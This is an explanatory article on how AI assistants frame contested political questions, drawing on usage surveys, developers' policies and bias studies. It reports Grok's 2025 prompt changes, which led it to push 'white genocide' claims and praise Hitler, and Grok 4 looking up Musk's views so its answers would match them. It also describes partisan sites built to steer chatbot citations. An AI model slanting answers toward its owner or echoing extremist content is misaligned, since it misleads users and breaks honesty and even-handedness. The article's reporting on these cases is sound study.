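# Default framing in AI assistants and its influence on public opinion

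## What is a default framing, and how many people meet one?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate more text. People use them for help with everyday matters such as recipes, spreadsheets and sore knees. Some also ask contested questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled. Any answer to such a question has to put some points first and leave others out. Default framing is the selection, order, emphasis and wording an assistant uses when the user hasn't asked for a particular viewpoint.

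### Two accurate answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The assistant could start with pay, answering that a higher minimum raises the earnings of low-paid workers, that economists who studied moderate increases have often found little or no job loss, and that some still worry about large increases in poorer regions. It could also start with jobs, answering that a minimum wage sets a floor on the price of labour, that employers hire fewer people once that floor is high enough, that researchers have found young workers losing hours in some places, and that supporters stress the gains to those who stay employed.

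Every sentence in both answers would pass a fact-check. But the pay-first answer presents higher earnings as fact and job losses as a worry some people have, while the jobs-first answer presents lost hiring as fact and gains in pay as a point supporters make. The pay-first answer also leaves out whether employers pay for the raise out of profits or customers pay through higher prices, and the jobs-first answer leaves out how often economists have looked for job losses after a moderate increase and found few.

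Every answer has a framing. Slant is a systematic tendency of answers to favour one political side, so it can only be seen across many questions. An assistant that discusses pay first when asked about the minimum wage, and costs first when asked about rent control, might have no slant. Researchers measure slant in different ways, so an assistant can have a slant by one study's measure and none by another's.

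An assistant's refusal to answer all or part of a question is also a default, since somebody's choices made refusing the normal response. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He recalled that it had once declined to discuss politics. This time it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, but not to tell him how to vote. His recollection isn't enough to tell whether the model had changed or only his wording, but he had not chosen either response.

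The same conversation contains a real case of selection. On immigration, ChatGPT listed several specific positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It listed none for Rachel Fetty Anderson, saying that she had published less on the subject and that it would not assign her generic Democratic positions without evidence. This rule is defensible, but it leaves a voter with details about one candidate's positions and nothing about the other's. An assistant that applied it everywhere would tend to give fuller accounts of incumbents, because they have voting records.

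Removing factual errors from an answer does not remove its framing. The Korean blog post *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) describes an audit of AI answers about elections, conducted by the US nonprofit States United. (An audit puts political questions or tasks to a model and scores the answers.) ChatGPT's rate of factual errors had fallen to 0%, but it left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers to questions about candidates for governor. These figures are second-hand, and leaving out the list does not necessarily help either party, but voters who have never heard of a candidate will not notice the omission.

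Framing also differs from overt persuasion, in which the assistant has instructions to change the user's mind and openly argues one side. The user can recognize that argument and discount it, as people do with a salesman's pitch. The pay-first answer gives no such warning, because it looks like information and is information.

### Why emphasis and presets could matter

Researchers in political communication have an explanation for how the order of true statements could change people's minds without fooling them. Most people hold several considerations about a policy at once, and the opinion they report depends on how heavily they weigh each. A simple way to write this is as a sum, v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …, where each v is how good or bad the person thinks the policy is on one consideration, and each w is the weight they give that consideration.

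A reader might rate a higher minimum wage +2 for its effect on low earners' pay and −2 for its effect on jobs. If she gives pay a weight of 0.7 and jobs 0.3, she is mildly in favour, at +0.8. If the weights are swapped, she is mildly against, at −0.8, though her beliefs about pay and jobs are the same. Emphasis changes the weights, whereas a new fact (or a lie) changes the ratings (the v's). Someone who rates the policy +2 on both counts is hard to move by emphasis, because her total stays at +2 whatever the weights. The two effects are harder to separate in real answers, because an answer that omits a body of research changes what the reader believes as well as what she dwells on.

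The "default" half of the term comes from research on choice, where researchers have repeatedly observed that people tend to keep a preset option even when it would be easy to change. An assistant's framing is also easy to change. A user who has read the pay-first answer can ask for the strongest opposing case and have it in seconds. But she has to suspect that the answer could have been framed differently, and this is harder to see in an answer than in a settings menu, where a preset is visibly a setting.

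### How many people use assistants, and which ones

The most detailed figures come from the United States. For *Americans and AI 2026*, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 49% said they use AI chatbots, and about a quarter said they use them daily. ChatGPT is used by 44%, Gemini by 24%, Microsoft's Copilot by 17%, Meta AI by 14%, Grok by 8% and Claude by 6%.

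These figures show how many people "ever use" each chatbot, not market shares, so a person who opens Gemini twice a year counts as much as one who uses it all day. The six figures add up to 113%, although only about half the population uses any chatbot, so many people must use several. According to the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), the pollsters asked everyone about ChatGPT but only about half the sample about each of the others, which makes the smaller figures somewhat less precise.

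Roughly nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT at least occasionally, since 49% of American adults use some chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT. A change in how ChatGPT opens its answers on the minimum wage could therefore reach nearly all American chatbot users. It would also reach both parties about equally, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents who lean toward either party. Use varies far more by age, from 66% among adults under 30 to 23% among those 65 and over.

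Worldwide user counts come from the companies themselves. OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. The company had announced 900 million in February. Google's parent company has claimed 1 billion users for the Gemini app, but Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) does not specify whether these are daily, weekly or monthly users, so the two totals are not comparable.

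### News and elections

Far fewer people use assistants for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an international survey, reports that 10% of respondents use them for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use is 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news.

Across the whole sample, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but the figure is 44% among users and 17% among everyone else. Using chatbots may make people trust them more, or people who distrust chatbots may simply avoid them. Either way, a general poll greatly understates how much the people who read the answers believe them.

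The most common news use among these users, at 42%, is asking a follow-up question. About a third ask for a summary, and a third ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. Both summaries and reliability judgements involve framing, because a summary selects what to include and emphasise, and a judgement about a source can affect how the user reads that source afterwards.

The share of Americans who get news from chatbots is also rising, though the figure depends a good deal on how the question is worded. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did. In its February survey, Pew asked a yes-or-no question, and only 13% of adults said yes. Six months of growth can hardly explain the gap between that 13%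 and the 35% who got news from chatbots at least rarely in August. More likely, people who rarely get news this way answered no in February because they don't think of it as something they do.

Even fewer people turned to chatbots for information about the November 2026 midterm elections. In a mid-October Pew survey of 5,273 adults, 8% were doing so (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (FingerLakes1.com, 2026, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*). These percentages come from 427 people and have a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points.

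An earlier poll suggested somewhat wider interest. For *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, caucusai (2026) and the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters in May which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. Fifteen percent said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for Google Search. The pollsters recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages, a weaker method than Pew's random sampling, and voters' intentions in May may not match their habits in October. Among voters undecided between the parties, only 9% expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of committed Democrats and 17% of committed Republicans.

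### How an assistant differs from a newspaper or a search page

Newspapers also frame issues, and they differ in how they cover the minimum wage. But a newspaper prints the same article for all its readers, so rivals can quote it and critics can collect a year's worth of its headlines. Many readers know roughly where their paper stands and chose it partly for that reason. A search engine's ranking steers people too, but the results page shows links from different publishers, so a reader who clicks on a trade union's page can also see a link to the employers' federation.

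An AI assistant answers each user privately, and it may combine dozens of sources that disagree with each other into a single answer. Another user may get different wording, and neither sees the other's answer, so outsiders have trouble noticing a pattern, let alone proving one. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher who studies AI's effects on behaviour, told NPR that it is hard to know which biases shape the answers because the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

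The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Users can question an assistant, which no newspaper allows, and people who use assistants for news say follow-up questions are what they ask most. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from AI to the original news source, compared with 19% from search. But these percentages cover all respondents, including the large majority who never use chatbots for news, so 4% is not the share of chatbot news users who click through. Only 9% of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, which means roughly four in ten of those users say they regularly click through. They are also more likely than search users to say they click to verify what they read. People overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share may be much lower.

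Search pages are also becoming more like assistants. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) found that 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Google withholds summaries for some breaking news but shows them for more contextual searches, where there is more room for framing. The summaries appear above a list of links, so users can still see alternatives. But they reach many more people than use chatbots for news, including people who never chose to consult an AI.

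### What limits the reach

Half of American adults do not use chatbots, and most non-users do not expect to start within a year. Politics is a minor use among the other half. In Pew's February survey, 42% of all adults used chatbots to search for information, 38% of employed adults used them at work, and a fifth of all adults asked them for medical advice. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* cites a Pew poll in which 1% of respondents turned first to a chatbot for breaking news, compared with 36% who turned to a preferred news organisation and 28% who used a search engine.

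People who use assistants for news tend to have other sources and, often, settled views. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use them for news weekly, as do 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right. On the weighted-sum picture, many of these people's considerations already favor the same side, so a change of emphasis would have little effect on their views. Together with the low interest among undecided voters, this suggests that assistants currently reach rather few of the people whose votes are most open to change.

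Contested questions may be more common than low political use suggests, because pollsters sort conversations by purpose and not by whether informed people disagree about the answer. Someone who asks if a vegan diet is better for the planet is looking for diet information, and a manager who wants a memo on hiring quotas is doing a work task. Neither would tell Pew that they had used a chatbot for politics, but both will get an answer with a framing.

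## Who decides how an assistant answers a contested question?

When a user asks ChatGPT whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy, a language model generates the reply, but people have already made choices at several stages that affect which points it includes and which come first. Some of those people had politics in mind, while others only wanted shorter or friendlier answers and may have changed the framing without meaning to.

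| Stage | Who makes the choices | How fast a change takes effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer's data staff, and anyone whose writing ends up in the collection | Months, because it takes a new model | Very little |
| Preference training | The developer, its raters and whoever writes their guidelines | Weeks or months | Only what the developer publishes |
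| Behaviour specification | A group of the developer's employees | Days to rewrite, often months for models to catch up | The full text at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| System prompt | Employees with access to the live product | Minutes or hours | The full text at Anthropic and xAI, brief notes at OpenAI |
| Web retrieval | The developer's search system and the owners of the pages it finds | Hours or days after a new page goes up | The links, but not why the system picked them |
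| App maker's and user's instructions | The app maker and the user | At once | Users know their own instructions but often not the app maker's |

### How a tax question becomes an answer

A model learns to write by predicting the next word across a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, and it picks up the arguments in that collection along with the grammar. If the case for taxing the rich appears more often than the case against, the model will tend to produce it more readily. The developer's staff choose what to collect and what to filter out, mostly to improve quality, so a political tilt at this stage is probably a side effect.

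Preference training then teaches the model which answers to give. Human raters, or other AI models, compare answers, and the training rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them written guidelines. Raters can affect the tax answer without any political motive. If they like answers that open with a clear benefit, the model will learn to open with one, and on this question the obvious benefit is revenue.

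Developers also use this stage on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards Claude for showing. One is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", and another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Anthropic had been training models on traits like these since early 2024, more than a year before it published this explanation.

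A behaviour specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should act. The two fullest are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company tries to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its current models do. It concedes that training can teach a model things the Spec forbids, and that a model may not apply what it learned to new situations. A user who gets a lopsided answer about tax can therefore use the Spec to show that OpenAI didn't intend it, but not to find out what caused it.

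The system prompt is the developer's fastest way to change an assistant's answers, because new wording applies from the next conversation. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt in full and has used it to tell Claude to prefer neutral terms and not to volunteer political opinions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a January 2026 change to ChatGPT's personality prompt in a couple of sentences, without giving the new wording. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't easily check this without the text of those messages.

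Some of the other changes in the notes do not appear political. A February 2026 update made one model more reliable at "placing the most important info upfront", and a March update cut unnecessary caveats. Both changes clearly improve an answer about a leaking tap, but people disagree about what the most important information is on the tax question. OpenAI's February note was about advice and how-to answers, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether political answers also changed, or whether the company used training or a prompt. OpenAI has also changed a model by accident. In January it unintentionally reduced how long one model thinks on its extended setting, and it did not restore the setting until 4 February.

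If the assistant searches the web, a search system picks some pages and the model uses them to write its answer. Under OpenAI's rules, the model generally should not follow instructions in retrieved pages, so it should not treat the words "recommend this tax plan" on a page as a command. It can still take its main points from a page that contains a good argument for the plan.

Many people also reach these models through other companies' apps, where the app maker adds its own instructions. In one example in the Spec, an app maker tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should give a plain no, followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know the app maker has overridden the neutral default, but generally allows it. Anthropic also lets companies that build on Claude configure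 it to reflect their own values. Users can override the default themselves by asking for the libertarian or socialist case, but they know they have done so.

### What the written policies require

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which is close to a definition of slanted framing. Under the Spec, the assistant should give context and take no stance on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal. But if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong. The OpenAI staff who write and approve the Spec decide which moral questions the assistant should answer clearly and which it should take no stance on.

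OpenAI's sample answer to the tax question shows how hard the rule is to follow. It opens with the benefits, stating in the assistant's own voice that higher taxes on the wealthy can raise significant revenue and that governments can use the money to improve people's lives. The costs come second and are worded more tentatively. The taxes "may have" unintended consequences, and "opponents suggest" that investment could suffer. OpenAI offers this as a compliant answer, and it covers both sides. But like the pay-first answer on the minimum wage, it presents one side's main point as fact and the other's mostly as something people argue. A single example doesn't amount to slant, and the writers may never have noticed the order.

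These passages come from the October 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI has updated it at least twice since, and its update notes list no change to the political rules. The August 2026 update clarified how assistants should treat false or unsupported premises, which could affect the answer a user gets to a tax question that contains a wrong figure.

Anthropic calls Claude's constitution the "final authority" on its vision for the model and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with that document. The constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant serving people across political divides. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) summarises the resulting principle as treating political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor".

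OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are similar but not identical. OpenAI wants the assistant to allocate attention to positions "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Very few economists favour a return to the gold standard, so a proportionate answer on whether a country should return to it would give that position a sentence or two, while Anthropic's standard of equal depth would give it as much room as the opposing view. OpenAI's rule also leaves open whose acceptance counts, and economists and voters may rank the same tax policies very differently. The two rules probably differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because Anthropic also requires factual accuracy and mainly tests whether Claude helps equally well when users on opposite sides make matching requests. Claude could pass that test and still give an unequal answer to a neutral question.

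Other developers have published less about politics. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Google says it aims for Gemini to offer several perspectives on political topics unless the user asks for a particular one. During the 2024 elections, it had Gemini decline many questions about candidates and parties. xAI, the company behind Grok, describes its goal as seeking the truth. This goal differs from balance, because an assistant that treats one side as correct has no reason to give the other much space.

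Companies also revise how they describe their aims. In January 2025, OpenAI removed a reference to a "politically unbiased" model from a policy paper (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*). That October, the company wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction".

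### The changes to Grok in 2025

xAI belongs to Elon Musk, and Grok replies to posts on his social network X, where anyone can read what it writes. This made its changes of default unusually public. In February 2025 users got Grok to print its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking, and xAI removed it.

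On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and started publishing Grok's prompts.

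The public could follow part of xAI's next change to Grok's instructions. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent since 2016. Musk replied that this was false and that Grok was parroting the legacy media. In early July, xAI added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

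A few days later xAI apologised and, in a fuller explanation, blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. It said the update, which was live for about 16 hours, had introduced old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. It also said the language model itself was not at fault. If this account is right, the prompt that xAI published was only part of the text reaching the model, and outsiders can check less from a published prompt than it seems.

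Users who asked Grok 4, the new model xAI launched that week, about Israel and the Palestinians could see it searching for Musk's posts before it answered. Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced this, found nothing in the prompt telling it to do so. xAI said the model had identified xAI as its maker and looked up the company's or Musk's views so that its answers would match them. Nobody seems to have ordered this, but it gave the owner's opinions a direct way to influence the assistant's answers. xAI changed the prompt to stop it.

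The New York Times put 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC, to successive versions of Grok and published the results in September 2025. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates. An owner can therefore shift an assistant's politics within days by rewriting a few sentences, but not precisely, since about a third of the answers moved the other way.

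### Do models share their makers' politics?

Grok is one product with an outspoken owner. Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues looked for a general pattern by testing 19 models from the United States, China, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes their study, which appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Without mentioning politics, they asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and thinkers born after 1850. They then gave each description back to the model, which rated how favourable it was on a five-point scale. They repeated this in the six official languages of the United Nations. To see which values went with favourable descriptions, they tagged each figure with concepts such as human rights or market regulation, taken from a scheme political scientists use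 for party manifestos.

Western models described people associated with human rights and inclusivity more favourably. Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability and economic control, and were more critical of people seen as dissidents in China. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini leaned towards progressive and environmentalist figures and Grok towards conservative nationalist ones, while Alibaba's Qwen had a more international outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

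The pattern is consistent with deliberate design, but also with companies training on whatever text is plentiful where they work. Two results help distinguish these explanations. The same model often leaned differently in Chinese than in English, and since the company is the same, the cause is probably the text in each language. Gemini and Grok, however, both come from American companies and presumably learned from much of the same English-language web, so choices made inside the companies better explain the gap between them. Those choices include data filtering and rater guidelines, and they need not have been politically motivated.

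The study has limits. Each model graded its own descriptions, so a score depends on how the model judged the text as well as on what it wrote. A favorable description of a politician also may not show how a model would answer a question about tax. The researchers did not measure the makers' ideology. De Bie said the models' views match what are "commonly perceived" to be those of their creators, so expectations may have influenced the comparison. He added that the effects may be fairly small in isolation. The models tested, including GPT-4, are also from an older generation, and OpenAI retired even the later GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

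### How outsiders get into the answer

People outside the companies have the most influence on an answer when the assistant searches the web, as it usually does for election questions. When Anthropic tried more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, including questions about candidates, key dates and voting procedures, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. Models may search less often for questions they can answer from their training, such as the one about taxing the wealthy.

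NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites made to look like local news, six on each side, and published the results in September 2026. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the text named no source except a partisan site, though further links sometimes appeared below it.

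ChatGPT did worst, citing such a site in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok did best, at 29.2%. If the 168 answers were split evenly, each chatbot gave only 24, so those rates represent 17 and 7 answers, and the smaller differences between the other chatbots mean little. NewsGuard also built the prompts around these sites, so a voter asking an ordinary question should not expect the 48.2% rate. NewsGuard has a commercial interest as well, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

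The analysts wrote that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). Their percentages count citations, though, and don't measure how much of a summary came from each cited page. In a broader test, Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure how often source selection was at fault.

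Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers NewsGuard examined, and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had been publishing much more often. If that explains the gap, the answers tilted left on this measure because those networks had posted more pages, which could have happened without any developer intending it.

One person can also influence how assistants answer. Weeks before the midterms, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited a voter guide called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that one man runs the site and built it with AI to influence chatbots. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides, but by the newspaper's second round of tests it was frequently linking to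 the Ballot Brief too.

NPR found a similar operation on the Democratic side. When asked which House candidates in a competitive Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that all 16 stories on the Beacon were about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each devoted to a single Democrat in a close race. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), ChatGPT cited at least one of the network's articles in 19 of NPR's test responses, about half. NPR couldn't establish who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

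The credit for the most detailed plan may have been accurate, in the sense that nobody had published a longer one. In the West Virginia conversation that NPR followed, ChatGPT gave more information about the candidate who had published more. Anyone who understands that tendency can exploit it by publishing more.

Most campaigns do this openly. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, built a tool called CampSight to track what voters learn about them from chatbots. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots had almost no information about his race. He got himself and his opponents profiled on the election site Ballotpedia so that it would list the contest. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the consultant Tim Chambers also advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, an archive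 of web pages. Developers use Common Crawl to train models, so what a campaign places there could still affect answers from models trained after the election.

Developers can resist some of this. Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting the fake local news sites that ChatGPT cited, so different search systems can produce different results from the same web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots also did well on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. A chatbot can check false stories like these against reliable reporting. However, the Kalamazoo Beacon's articles about McCann's affordability plan could all be true, and a fact-check would not reveal that the site writes about nobody else.

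## Do the assistants' answers lean politically?

Most researchers who have tested AI models for slant have found a lean to the left of centre, at least by American standards. The size of the lean varies with the model, the issue, the country and the method of measurement. Some researchers give the model a political questionnaire, which usually forces it to take a side. Others analyse the essays, speeches and posts it writes, or ask members of the public whether its answers seem slanted. The last two methods come closer to measuring default framing because they leave the model free to present both sides, hedge or decline, as it would with an ordinary user.

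### Questionnaires

In a questionnaire audit, researchers give a model the kind of quiz that voters take online. The model responds to statements such as "the rich should pay more tax" on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the quiz's scoring rules turn the answers into a position on a chart. The quiz costs little to run, so researchers can test many models repeatedly.

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave three such quizzes to 26 models, ten times each. The best known is the Political Compass, whose 62 statements place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They report that 96.3% of the models landed in the libertarian-left quarter and none in either right-hand quarter. No whole number out of 26 gives 96.3%, so "nearly all" is the safest reading.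 The lean was also consistent across repeat runs. On most axes, differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs accounted for the rest.

The "libertarian" part of the label is doubtful, though. SapplyValues, another of the quizzes, scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism. The models' positions on the Compass's social axis were almost uncorrelated with their authority scores (0.05) but fairly strongly correlated with their cultural progressivism scores (0.64, ignoring the sign). A culturally progressive model therefore tended to land in the libertarian half of the Compass whatever its answers about state power. Even the two quizzes' economic axes correlated only moderately (0.55). The quizzes give better evidence of the general direction of the lean than of any model's exact position.

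They may also be a poor guide to what a model does on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had the same models label the political bias of about 1,000 news articles, and the models often marked neutral articles as left-leaning. A model that treated its own left-leaning position as the centre should have marked them as right-leaning instead. The audit also included models that users of the main apps no longer encounter, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

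Candidates in Danish elections fill in online tests so that voters can compare answers with them. In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark gave statements from these tests to models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that all the models' answers fell at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. Stephanie Brandl, who led the study, said that colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands had found the same.

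The Danish team also tested voting advice by building fictitious voters out of real candidates' answers and asking chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and the free-market Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. A left-wing lean can't explain this pattern, since one of the favoured parties is on the right. The models may simply know too little about Danish politics, because they learn mostly from English-language and typically American sources. This result matters more for users than the models' own quiz scores, since a conservative voter who followed the advice could end up choosing a right-wing party that fits their views less well than another.

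### Texts written on ordinary tasks

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and the option a model picks when forced to choose can differ from the view it expresses when writing freely. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore built *IssueBench*, a test based on real conversations. They removed the subject from thousands of users' writing requests, leaving 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. A language model then classified the resulting texts as for the issue, against it or neutral.

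The researchers tested eight models in November 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For 20 of the issues, they could compare the texts with the views of US voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer policy questions. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20. Even when closer to Democrats, the models sometimes differed from them. For example, the models wrote mostly against the death penalty, while Democrats on the site were almost evenly split. On ten issues the models took a more extreme position than either party's voters. The volunteers may not be typical of their parties, and most of the models were small ones that anyone can download.

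*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting quizzes and added ten of its own. It combined the 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, and gave them to models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models produced about 148,000 texts in July and August 2026.

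The researchers scored each model on a proposal using only the neutral wording. A text wholly in favour counted +2, one mostly in favour +1, a balanced text 0, one mostly against −1 and one wholly against −2. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and it refused three times. Excluding the refusals, its score is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) ÷ 74, or about −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

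| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |

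Grok took the more conservative side on all six of these proposals, which Bruinsma and colleagues chose because the models disagreed about them. The right-hand column is harder to interpret, because the other five models appear to support both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, and to lean towards prison for children. The wording of the requests probably explains much of this. One "neutral" request, in the researchers' English translation, asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. With the neutral wording, no model argued against any of the 107 proposals in more than half of its texts on that proposal. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the scores.

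ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the proposals, and Grok on only nine. When the researchers compared the scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, the centre-left Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but the margins were not statistically significant. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bastiaan Bruinsma concludes that the models don't support any party and often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

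The distance measure may bias the results towards this conclusion. The voting quizzes give each party a position of ±1 or ±2 and never 0, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would come out nearest to whichever party had given the mildest answers. This could partly explain the Social Democrats' small lead. The classifier was also a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones. Röttger and colleagues did check their own classifier this way and found that it almost never labelled a text in favour as one against.

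### Ratings by human readers

A classifier can identify which side a text argues for, but not whether readers will find it slanted. To measure readers' perceptions, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked 10,007 Americans to judge the answers without seeing the models' names. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 judgments, an average of 18 per person.

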